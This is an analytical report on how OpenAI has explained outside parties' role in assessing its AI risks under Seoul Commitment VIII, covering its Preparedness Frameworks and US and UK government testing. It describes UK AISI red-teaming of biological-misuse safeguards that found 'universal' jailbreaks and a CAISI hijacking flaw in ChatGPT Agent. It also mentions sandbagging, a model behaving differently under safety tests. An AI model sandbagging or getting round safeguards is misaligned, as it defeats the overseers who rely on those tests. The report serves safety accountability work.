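# OpenAI and Seoul Commitment VIII: how it has explained outsiders' part in assessing its AI risks

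## What Commitment VIII asks of OpenAI

OpenAI was one of sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The British and South Korean governments secured these voluntary promises, which cover the most capable AI models. The first summit had taken place six months earlier at Bletchley Park in England. *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), a UK government press release from the day of the signing, also lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, Zhipu.ai in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates among the signatories.

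Each company's main promise was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's own rulebook for severe risks: how it will measure them, at what point it would call them intolerable, and what it will do to keep its models below that point. OpenAI already had one, the Preparedness Framework of December 2023, and in a post on the day of signing OpenAI (2024) described the new commitments as "aligning with steps we have already taken". Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined on 7 February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported, only days before the deadline. By December 2025 twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, going by the list in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). (METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.)

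The commitments carry no penalty for a company that breaks them. In the British press release, Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed them but added that they "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. The public can do that only if the companies disclose what they do, which the last two paragraphs of the text cover.

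AGORA's archive copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has a preamble and eight numbered paragraphs. Paragraphs I to V cover assessing and limiting risk, VI covers accountability inside the company, and VII and VIII cover transparency.

### The wording of the paragraph

Under Commitment VIII, a signatory must "explain how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing the risks of its models, the adequacy of its safety framework, and its adherence to that framework. The commitment lists governments, civil society, academics and the public as external actors. The list begins with "such as", so other outsiders, like a private testing firm, also count.

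Under Commitment VIII, a signatory promises to explain whatever part outsiders play in assessing its AI risks, but it does not promise to involve them. A list of partner organisations would not be enough, because it leaves out nearly everything a reader would want to know about their role. The commitment does not specify what a full explanation should include, but *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) comes close to providing a checklist. It covers the practical choices involved when an outside party checks a company against its own framework: who does the checking, what information they see, how they reach a verdict, how much is published, how the findings affect the release decision, and when the check happens. A company that answered these questions for each kind of outside assessment would, by any reasonable standard,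 have explained how outsiders take part.

The qualifier "if at all" removes any duty to involve outsiders. A company could meet the letter of Commitment VIII by publishing one sentence saying that nobody outside the company assesses its models, its framework or its compliance with it. Another company would fail the commitment if it gave a dozen outside laboratories early access to its models and delayed a launch because of what they found, but published only that it "works with external experts", even though it would almost certainly be doing more for safety than the first.

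There is some sense in this, though it looks perverse. A reader who knows that nobody outside checked a model can discount the company's assurances, but one who reads only about unnamed experts cannot tell how far to trust the result. Whether outsiders took part in OpenAI's assessments and whether OpenAI explained how are therefore separate questions, and a good record on one is no evidence about the other. The difference is easy to lose. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, a news report from the time, described the pledge as one to explain how outsiders are involved "in the risk assessment process", omitting the words "if at all" and two of the three things to be assessed.

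Assessing each of these takes different work by different people. Take a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Biologists who test how much it helps a novice are assessing the model's risks. Someone who reads the company's framework and argues that its danger threshold is too high, or that it omits a kind of harm, is assessing adequacy. Someone who goes through the company's records to see whether it ran the promised tests before release and put the required safeguards in place is checking adherence. Adequacy and adherence are separate questions, since a company can fully follow a weak framework or skip many of the steps in an excellent one.

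Homewood and colleagues also distinguish reviews of compliance from reviews of adequacy and from audits of AI systems. They argue that adherence is especially hard for outsiders to judge, because the people who carry out a framework know far more about it than everyone else. Even senior managers, board members and other employees may not know whether the company is following its framework. An outside reviewer might learn more than a manager, since employees sometimes tell auditors about problems they have not reported to management.

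### The pledges around it

Paragraph VII is a general commitment to be open with the public about how signatories carry out paragraphs I to VI. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or "divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the ...". It should still share the more detailed material, as appropriate, with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments" (in OpenAI's case, the US government).

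Read literally, the exception does not extend to Commitment VIII. Paragraph VII covers "the above (I-VI)", and Commitment VIII comes after it and has no exception of its own. OpenAI could argue that a private letter to a government might be enough, because under the heading over both paragraphs the companies promise only to be "appropriately transparent", and because the word "public" in Commitment VIII describes a possible participant, not the audience for the explanation. This argument is weak, because the same heading says the companies owe transparency to "external actors, including governments", and a private letter to a government would not provide transparency to academics or civil society.

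Little in a proper explanation would need to stay secret. The results of a biological weapons test may be too dangerous to publish, but a company can generally say that a government laboratory ran the test for three weeks on a version of the model without its usual refusals. There will be some exceptions, such as when a contract lets the outside tester control what anyone may publish, but a company can disclose that restriction too.

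In the preamble, signatories separately pledge to carry out "internal and external red-teaming", meaning deliberate attempts by staff and outsiders to make a model behave dangerously. Under paragraph I, their risk assessments should also take account of outside evaluations as appropriate, including those by independent evaluators and home governments. Paragraph II covers risk thresholds, which companies should set with input from trusted actors.

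These pledges make it harder for a company to answer "nobody" about its models' risks or its framework. A company that gave that answer about risks would satisfy Commitment VIII but admit to breaking the preamble. If it gave that answer about its framework, readers could ask what had happened to the outside input on thresholds, although giving input on a threshold is a smaller task than assessing a whole framework. No other part of the text contains a promise to let an outsider check a company's adherence to its framework, since paragraph VI covers only *internal* accountability. A signatory can answer "nobody" about adherence with no consequence except embarrassment, and only Commitment VIII requires it to answer at all.

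### What the text leaves open

The explanation has no required form. A company could put it in its safety framework, in the reports it publishes with each model, in a blog post, or in remarks scattered across all of these. Under the preamble, signatories will demonstrate how they have met the commitments by publishing a framework before the French summit. This suggests that the explanation belonged in that framework and was due by February 2025, though that is an inference. Anyone assessing OpenAI's answer has to decide whether remarks in several places add up to an explanation, and reasonable assessors could disagree.

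Commitment VIII also sets no minimum level of detail and no schedule for updating the explanation. The preamble commits companies to provide "public updates", including their reasons, if their approach changes, but it sets no deadline. The two host governments did not appoint anyone to judge compliance. Outside groups, including the watchdog Midas Project in its Seoul Tracker, have judged it by their own criteria. The text has not become more precise since; the change log on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records only additions to the list of signatories.

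Voluntary AI pledges often have this problem. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored sixteen companies on an earlier set of promises, which the first companies made to the US government in July 2023. The researchers broke eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence from the companies themselves. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, against an average of 53%. The researchers criticised the commitments for vague wording and for lacking any mechanism to monitor them, and recommended that future pledges specify both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it.

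They also had to attach a caveat to their scores. The companies had mostly not promised to publish what they did, so a zero could mean that a company had done nothing or that it had done the work without disclosing it. The caveat doesn't apply to Commitment VIII, because there the companies promised to explain. The commitment is vague about how much explanation is enough, but a company that gives none has not kept it, whatever it does internally.

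### How OpenAI decides on a release

Outsiders can affect a release only if their findings reach the people who decide on it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its rulebook, sets out the steps before deployment. Staff run automated tests on each model the framework covers, checking for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. They put the results into a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a danger threshold, or ask for deeper investigation.

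If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report on the planned protections and the risk that would remain. The Safety Advisory Group then recommends release, asks for more testing of the protections, or finds them insufficient and proposes changes. The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints its members for one-year terms, makes the final decision, and can do so without the group taking part. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), written for the Paris summit, says the committee can delay a release until its safety concerns are resolved.

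This sequence has been fairly stable. OpenAI outlined the same steps in its post on the day of signing, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document for regulators in California and the European Union, refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for the details. The sequence may change, though. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model came near a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI was still judging the model by the framework's Critical threshold in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026. The oversight bodies were still in place in October, when three dismissed safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, addressed their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee,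 among others, as holders of "oversight responsibility for safety".

Outsiders could take part in this process at several points. Specialists could help write the tests. A third-party evaluator could test the model during the deeper investigation, or try to defeat the safeguards before the Safety Advisory Group rules on them. The group could also ask an independent expert for an opinion on the evidence. In each case, the outsider would give evidence about the model's risks to people inside OpenAI, who would then decide.

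Outsiders could assess the framework's adequacy during the review that OpenAI undertakes to conduct at least once a year. OpenAI also undertakes to document the reports that reach the Safety Advisory Group, the group's decisions and its reasoning, and an outside reviewer with access to those records could assess adherence by comparing them with the framework's rules. Without such a reviewer, the Safety Advisory Group oversees adherence to a procedure in which it is a main participant. The directors on the board committee add a check, but they are part of OpenAI's governance, so counting them as "external actors" would stretch the phrase.

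Commitment VIII can be assessed with the table below, which has a row for each actor and a column for each of the three objects. It also has a row for third-party evaluators, because they do much of the outside testing and "such as" leaves room for them. A truthful "none" would be an adequate entry. So would a specific description like this invented one, for governments and the risks of models: "A government laboratory tests every new frontier model for three weeks before release, without the usual refusals, and reports to the Safety Advisory Group, which must reply in writing but may overrule it." An entry such as "We partner closely with governments around the world to make AI safe", also invented, would be inadequate because it gives almost no information.

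| External actor | Risks of models | Adequacy of the safety framework | Adherence to the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | | | |
| Civil society | | | |
| Academics | | | |
| The public | | | |
| Third-party evaluators | | | |

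## What OpenAI wrote, and how outsiders judged it

OpenAI's answer to Commitment VIII is spread across six documents, dated from December 2023 to May 2026. Only the February 2025 progress update reports on the Seoul commitments as such, and it does not mention Commitment VIII. The oldest promise in the six documents is also the firmest. Overall, OpenAI wrote a fair amount about outsiders who test its models, little about outsiders who judge its framework, and almost nothing about outsiders who check whether it follows the framework.

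### The audit promise of 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) came out five months before the Seoul pledge. It centred on a Scorecard, a regularly updated table of how dangerous OpenAI's models were in each risk category, before and after safety measures. OpenAI promised that the Scorecard evaluations and the matching safety measures "will be audited by qualified, independent third-parties". The auditors would either reproduce the findings or review the methods, to make sure OpenAI reported its results accurately. OpenAI also promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to model releases for testing.

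This promise came closer to letting outsiders check OpenAI's adherence than anything in the later documents. However, the auditors would look at test results and safety measures, but not at whether the leadership then followed the framework's rules on release. The Safety Advisory Group would decide how often to hold audits, with no minimum frequency. OpenAI planned to make the audit records visible to its board and, with some redactions, to its staff, but did not promise to publish them.

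Two invented scenarios at the end of the document illustrate the idea. In one, a new model turns out to be highly persuasive, staff add protections, and a third-party audit confirms that these are sufficient before release. In the other, OpenAI expects a model in training to reach a critical level of danger in hacking, and an audit has to confirm the protections before it does. In both scenarios, OpenAI added in parentheses "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found", but it did not explain what would happen if it found none.

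### What OpenAI told the two summits

On the day it signed the commitments, OpenAI published a list of ten safety practices. One was testing models "internally and externally" before release, and OpenAI reported that more than 70 outside experts had helped assess the risks of GPT-4o. Another was working with governments, which included "collaborating to pilot government and other third party assurance". OpenAI did not name any government or describe a pilot. The phrase may have covered the audits it had promised five months earlier, but OpenAI did not say so. The same item opens with "We partner with governments around the world", which closely resembles the invented example of an inadequate entry given above. The last item, on how OpenAI makes release decisions, gives no role to anyone outside the company.

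The progress update for the Paris summit followed in February 2025. In it, OpenAI combined the pledges from Bletchley and Seoul and grouped its response under three themes: frontier risk, safety best practices, and societal impact. The Seoul text did not require OpenAI to address the commitments one by one, and the update did not do so. As a result, readers can't tell which passage is meant to answer which commitment, or whether OpenAI overlooked one.

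OpenAI put most of its material on outsiders under "Implementing Safety Best Practices". This is an odd place for it, because OpenAI introduced that part as covering "non-frontier risks" but used it to describe how METR and Apollo Research, another private testing organisation, had strengthened its frontier risk assessments. OpenAI also mentioned public rewards for finding security flaws, an invitation to safety researchers to apply for early access to its next models, and a Red Teaming Network of individual experts, research institutions and civil society organisations. Its agreements with the US AISI and UK AISI come later, under "Transparency and Information Sharing".

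The update identifies participants, some of whom belong to groups that Commitment VIII lists, but it gives much less detail on the practical questions that Homewood and colleagues raise about outside reviews. OpenAI did not explain what access METR or Apollo had, how long they worked, or what would have happened if they had found something alarming. It also described the Scorecard without reporting whether anyone had audited it. If nobody had, OpenAI could easily have said so, because Commitment VIII asks companies to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved.

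In the shorter post that accompanied the update, OpenAI (2025) explained that it was revising its framework in keeping with the requirement in Paragraph VI of the Seoul commitments to "continuously review internal accountability and governance frameworks". It gave no such explanation for Commitment VIII.

### The conditions in the 2025 framework

OpenAI replaced the beta Preparedness Framework with version 2 on 15 April 2025. The planned rewrite had apparently not appeared by 1 September 2026, when OpenAI was still linking to the version 2 announcement.

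Version 2 omits the audit promise, which in 2023 was one of three accountability measures, alongside outside access and safety drills (rehearsals for an emergency). In the new change log, OpenAI listed twelve key changes and explained why it gave the drills lower priority, but it did not mention the audits. Version 2 also dropped the Scorecard, which the audits were to cover, so one could argue that the promise no longer applied. OpenAI could still have promised an audit of the Capabilities Report, which does much the same job.

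What version 2 has is a section called "Transparency and external participation", which gives outsiders three possible roles, each with conditions:

- OpenAI will work with third parties to test abilities "if we deem" that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".
- It will work with them to test safeguards if it judges this to be warranted and if high-quality testing is available. It "may seek this out in particular" for models above the High threshold.
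- The Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to get an independent expert opinion on the evidence.

OpenAI's example of a reason for deeper testing is the result of its own Capabilities Report, which rests on automated tests that its staff run. If those tests stay below their warning levels, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is not dangerous enough to need anything further. An outside evaluator would be most valuable when the company's own tests have missed something, but nothing in the framework would prompt OpenAI to call one in then. Tests could miss something because of "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in a safety test than under real conditions. The same document lists sandbagging as a risk OpenAI was still learning to measure. The group can ask for outside testing anyway, and OpenAI wrote of "periodic deeper dives" to validate its automated tests, but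 it set no schedule for them.

The framework does not require outside testing of a model at any level of capability. Above the High threshold, OpenAI "may" seek outside tests of its safeguards. At the Critical threshold, the framework calls for safeguards even during development, but for models that may be approaching it, the Safety Advisory Group "retains discretion" over when to request deeper evaluations.

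Outsiders would also struggle to notice a broken promise. If OpenAI releases a model and reports no outside evaluation, it may have judged that the release did not warrant one, found no suitable tester, or had no feasible way to give a willing tester access. It may also have failed to do what it promised. OpenAI promised to publish the scope of its testing for major releases, which should reveal whether an outside test took place, but it did not promise to give the reason when there was none. Promising to do so would have left its flexibility intact and come much closer to explaining "how, if at all" outsiders take part.

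The section does explain one thing, which is how OpenAI uses any opinion that experts give. The opinion becomes part of the analysis that the Safety Advisory Group considers before making its recommendation, as one piece of evidence among others.

All three roles concern the risks of models and the safeguards on them. OpenAI opened the chapter by saying that the public, governments and other companies should be able to "trust in our adherence to this policy", but it gave none of them a way to check that adherence. Only employees have a channel for reporting violations. The nearest thing to an outside check is in an appendix on security, which requires regular third-party audits of the controls that protect highly capable models from theft and tampering. These audits cover one part of what the framework demands. OpenAI did not qualify that part with "if we deem", possibly because security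 auditing is an established profession with standards to audit against.

OpenAI's record on adequacy is slightly better. It wrote that it draws "where appropriate" on feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government when it decides which risks to track. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's post introducing version 2, thanks external researchers and other companies for their "invaluable insights". Outsiders therefore probably influenced the framework, but OpenAI did not identify the researchers or what they had criticised. It was more specific about its competitors, crediting Meta's framework in footnotes with informing the criteria for choosing risks and noting that the new reports parallel Anthropic's.

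*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an unsolicited online critique, found version 2 better organised than the beta but complained that OpenAI had not specified how sure it must be that its safeguards work, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". This also affects outside testers, who can report how often they defeat a safeguard but have no threshold in the framework to compare the result with.

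### The Hiroshima report and the 2026 framework

On the same day as version 2, OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire appeared on a website of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. The questionnaire is part of the Hiroshima process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI. One question, almost the same as the one Commitment VIII raises about the risks of models, is whether the company uses independent outside expertise to assess risks, "and if yes, how". OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers "Yes" and refers to an earlier answer on testing.

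That earlier answer has more detail than any of the framework texts. More than 100 outside testers, from 29 countries and speaking 45 languages, worked on GPT-4o over several months before its release, using versions from several stages of training. OpenAI added that the US and British institutes, METR and Apollo provided "an additional layer of validation for key risks" and that their results informed its review of models. It said it reports their findings in system cards "where possible and relevant", but it mostly referred readers elsewhere for details of their work.

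OpenAI also wrote in the report that a Deployment Safety Board it shares with Microsoft reviews launches "in certain circumstances", a detail absent from both versions of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did not specify the circumstances or what the board can do, but these reviews could be the most direct part that any outsider plays in a release. Microsoft is outside OpenAI, so the open-ended list in Commitment VIII arguably covers it, although a major investor is hardly an independent assessor.

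In the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, the most recent of the six documents, OpenAI wrote that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" and other stakeholders to help assess risks or decide whether safeguards are sufficient. This input "may include" independent evaluations, attacks on safeguards and expert opinions for the Safety Advisory Group. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework gave outsiders the same three roles in 2025, but there OpenAI said it *would* work with them once its conditions were met. Under the 2026 wording, OpenAI could use no outsiders at all and still comply. The older promise still stands, since OpenAI (2026) wrote in the accompanying post that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

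This document also explicitly covers adequacy and adherence. OpenAI will itself assess at least once a year whether the framework is adequate, and if it finds that it has failed to follow the parts that implement the EU's code of practice, it will draw up a plan to correct this. Its legal department oversees updates, and everyone listed as able to propose one works for the company or sits on its Safety Advisory Group. The boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the Irish subsidiary oversee material changes, which OpenAI will publish with its reasons within 30 days. It has not promised to publish any failures it finds. Most of the table's cells for adequacy and adherence would accurately read "none", but OpenAI has not stated this.

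OpenAI has a reasonable case for flexible wording. It releases models often, and some outside studies, such as those in which novices attempt laboratory work with a model's help, take a lot of time and money. Requiring one for every release would waste scarce testers' time on minor updates. OpenAI could also point out that it had published a safety framework before anyone asked it to in Seoul, and that cautious wording is natural in a document for regulators. These points support discretion over when to test, but they do little to justify silence about how OpenAI used that discretion, which is what Commitment VIII is about.

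OpenAI has since written in more detail about private evaluators. It published *Strengthening safety with external testing* in November 2025. It then wrote a set of principles for assessors, which Constantin (2026) reported in September in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November 2026. These texts cover particular working arrangements and do not change the wording of the two frameworks.

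### What the outside graders measured

The Seoul Tracker is the best-known attempt to grade companies on the Seoul commitments. When The Midas Project (2025) announced its results that February, Anthropic ranked highest, no company had a grade above B-, and six had an F. Ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. The announcement names Meta, xAI and Mistral among the ten, but not OpenAI.

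The Midas Project's findings about OpenAI concern the content of the company's framework. It credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously or deceptively. It criticised all the companies' risk thresholds, including OpenAI's, as vague and incomplete. None of the findings it announced is about the part outsiders play. The overall grade doesn't show how well OpenAI explained that part either, because a company's thresholds can be vague or precise however well it explains its outside testing.

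Those first grades date from February 2025, when OpenAI's framework was still the beta, which promised third-party audits, so they cannot reflect the looser wording that came two months later. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's executive director, asked readers not to take the grades too seriously and to treat them as one opinionated view, mainly of the policies as written.

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored the frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It found that vague commitments made it hard to "determine whether commitments have been kept". The phrases "if we deem" and "when available and feasible" create this difficulty. A company that adopted every leading practice already used by its peers would score 54%, three times the median of 18%.

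OpenAI did much better when the graders looked at its conduct. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked it first on risk assessment, partly because of its "diverse engagement with external testing". Its overall grade was a C, against a C+ for Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The same reviewers found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. OpenAI's dropped audit promise fits that pattern. If the institute is right about the testing, OpenAI involves outsiders more than its frameworks require.

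## Testing by the US and British governments

Commitment VIII lists governments first among external actors, and the US and British governments have tested OpenAI's models since 2024. They examined what the models could do and how well the safeguards held. In the tests they have described, neither government set out to judge the Preparedness Framework or OpenAI's adherence to it, so this work covers only the risks of models. The public's main source of information about the testing was the government testers in 2024, OpenAI in 2025, and often a journalist quoting unnamed officials in 2026.

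### The agreement of August 2024

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), a new testing body within the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, its memorandum with OpenAI set up a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after their public release. The purpose was joint research on how to evaluate models' abilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. US AISI also planned to suggest safety improvements to OpenAI, in close collaboration with the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), which the British government founded in 2023.

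NIST summarised the memorandum in its announcement but did not reproduce the text. The summary leaves out how long before release the institute would get a model, who decides which models are "major", whether OpenAI has to respond to the feedback, and what either side may publish. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memorandum was also not legally binding. OpenAI could presumably have withheld a model without breaking any law. Three months after the Seoul summit, the public knew that a government would take part in assessing OpenAI's models but knew very little about how it would do so.

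### The o1 evaluation

The first detailed answer came on 18 December 2024, when the two institutes published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model, which OpenAI had released on 5 December. The evaluation consisted of a short overview from NIST titled *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* and a long technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024).

The institutes had tested a pre-release version in three areas: hacking, biology, and software and AI development. Each ran its own tests. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the US institute with hacking, and others from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. The institutes compared the pre-release version with four models that were already public: OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, and two versions of Anthropic's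 Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In the main results below, a hacking task counts as solved if the model managed it at least once in ten attempts.

| Test | Tester | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US AISI | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking tasks at the level of a technical non-expert | UK AISI | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking tasks at the level of an apprentice (1–3 years' experience) | UK AISI | 36% | 46% |
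| Improving machine-learning models (100% = the most that humans achieved) | US AISI | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 57% | 58% |

Overall, o1 was about as capable as models that were already publicly available, except in cryptography, where it solved three challenges that none of the others did. Its ten-point lead in the first row is only slightly larger than the standard error of each score (about eight points), although o1 solved every challenge that any of the other models solved. (One summary in the technical report gives o1's apprentice-level score as 46%, but the detailed results and the overview both give 36%.) In biology, US AISI found o1 roughly comparable to the best of the other models on multiple-choice research questions, and better when it could use specialist software. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings.

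The institutes acknowledged several limits to their testing. They had access to the model for "a limited period", whose length they did not specify. The early version they tested had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so a better-adjusted version might have scored higher. It also lacked some of the public version's safeguards. UK AISI wrote that it could not estimate the upper limit of o1's hacking abilities in the time available. Both institutes warned against reading the results as an indication of whether any model was "safe or appropriate for release".

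The US and British government testers shared their initial findings with OpenAI before the launch, early enough in principle for the Safety Advisory Group to consider them. NIST's overview does not record what OpenAI did with the findings, and OpenAI's account, in its Hiroshima answers four months later, is very general. There may have been nothing to change, since o1 looked no more dangerous than its competitors in most respects, but OpenAI could have explained that in one sentence.

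Even so, readers of the o1 report can learn who tested the model, on which tasks, with which tools and with what results. That is much of what Homewood and colleagues would want to know about an outside review. However, this information came from the governments, and under Commitment VIII the explanation should come from the company. For this one test, OpenAI could have met the commitment with little effort by referring readers to the report and adding how long the institutes had the model and whether their findings made any difference.

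### ChatGPT Agent and the biological safeguards

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI itself gave details of its work with both institutes in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*. By then the US institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its British counterpart had become the AI Security Institute, still abbreviated as UK AISI.

CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI's team used early access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI reported fixing the problem within one business day.

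This work was useful, but it differed in kind from the involvement NIST had announced in 2024. CAISI seems to have found the flaws after the launch, so they could not have influenced the decision to release the product. The flaws also mainly concerned the product's security, more than whether the underlying model had dangerous abilities.

UK AISI's part was larger. From May 2025 its staff tried to defeat OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave them:

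- prototypes of safeguards that it had not made public
- versions of its models with some of the usual refusals removed
- its internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger
- test conditions with particular protections switched off, including the system that bans accounts.

The two teams met roughly once a week. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would attack it again. This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to changes in the product, others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies or to further training of the filters that detect dangerous requests. OpenAI did not say how long the fixes took or how many reports led to no change.

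By OpenAI's account, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Its testers could still find "universal" attacks, which get past the whole system on many requests, but towards the end of the testing this took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI argued that an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before succeeding. It also said that the testers had advantages no real attacker would have, which makes the failures they found harder to exploit in practice.

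OpenAI's update comes much closer to properly answering Commitment VIII than anything in its frameworks. In it, OpenAI names the government body that took part and describes what access it had, how the work proceeded and what changed as a result. OpenAI did not explain whether the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August depended at all on UK AISI's findings. It described the work as continuous and not tied to a particular launch, which may be a better way to improve safeguards but makes the testers' influence on a release harder to see.

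The update has a different weakness from the o1 report. The public has to take most of it on OpenAI's word. NIST (2025) briefly stated that CAISI had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to identify security issues, and referred readers to the companies' websites for details. UK AISI did much the same. These statements are some evidence that OpenAI's account is true, because a government body is unlikely to direct readers to an account it believes to be false, but they are weaker evidence that the account is complete. If UK AISI had been unhappy with OpenAI's response to one of its reports, a reader of these three documents would not know.

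### American testing in 2026

In 2026 the US government became more involved in model releases but told the public less about its tests. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of advanced models. That week OpenAI announced that it would comply by letting the government review its models before release (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). This was a smaller change than it sounded, because the 2024 memorandum already provided for access before release.

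The testing framework that followed from the order covers only hacking ability, and companies can choose whether to take part. The White House completed it by the August deadline, according to an official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Talks about the next steps were still under way. If a company joined, the government would assess that one kind of risk, but the public would learn that the company had joined and what the testers found only if someone disclosed it.

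The government could also affect a release more directly. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report republished by ChinaTechNews, described how officials had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models. The administration had asked OpenAI to restrict its release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. Both accounts can be true because a request is not a formal approval, but a company may find it hard to refuse. It is unclear whether a test of the model led to the request. If it did, a government's assessment changed how OpenAI released a model, and readers of Commitment VIII would most want OpenAI to explain that kind of role.

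In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the executive order into effect. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter to two White House officials on 30 June, summarised in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He argued largely from competition with China. Budd (2026) wrote that more published research from CAISI would help American developers of models and benchmarks. CAISI had not resumed publication by November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

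By then the body had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and had no permanent leader. In April the government had hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head while keeping his existing job, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*. CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

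Some people also question CAISSI's independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to suit the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and money.

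The evidence for interference is thin so far. Most of these accounts come from unnamed people, and they concern reporting lines. None includes a case of someone changing a test result, though outsiders would have had a hard time spotting one after CAISI stopped publishing. The law also offers little protection. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains that CAISI's responsibilities, including its voluntary agreements with AI companies, have no basis in statute.

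OpenAI isn't responsible for the reported instruction to CAISI to stop publishing. It has argued that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced models and that this should strengthen CAISI. But the instruction was given to CAISI, and OpenAI made its own promise in Seoul to explain outsiders' part in assessing its risks. When a government tester can no longer describe its work, the company's description becomes more valuable, even though the company has an obvious interest in how it reads.

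### British testing in 2026

UK AISI continued to publish under its own name. In one analysis, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview had shown some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. It also openly reported a failure of its own.

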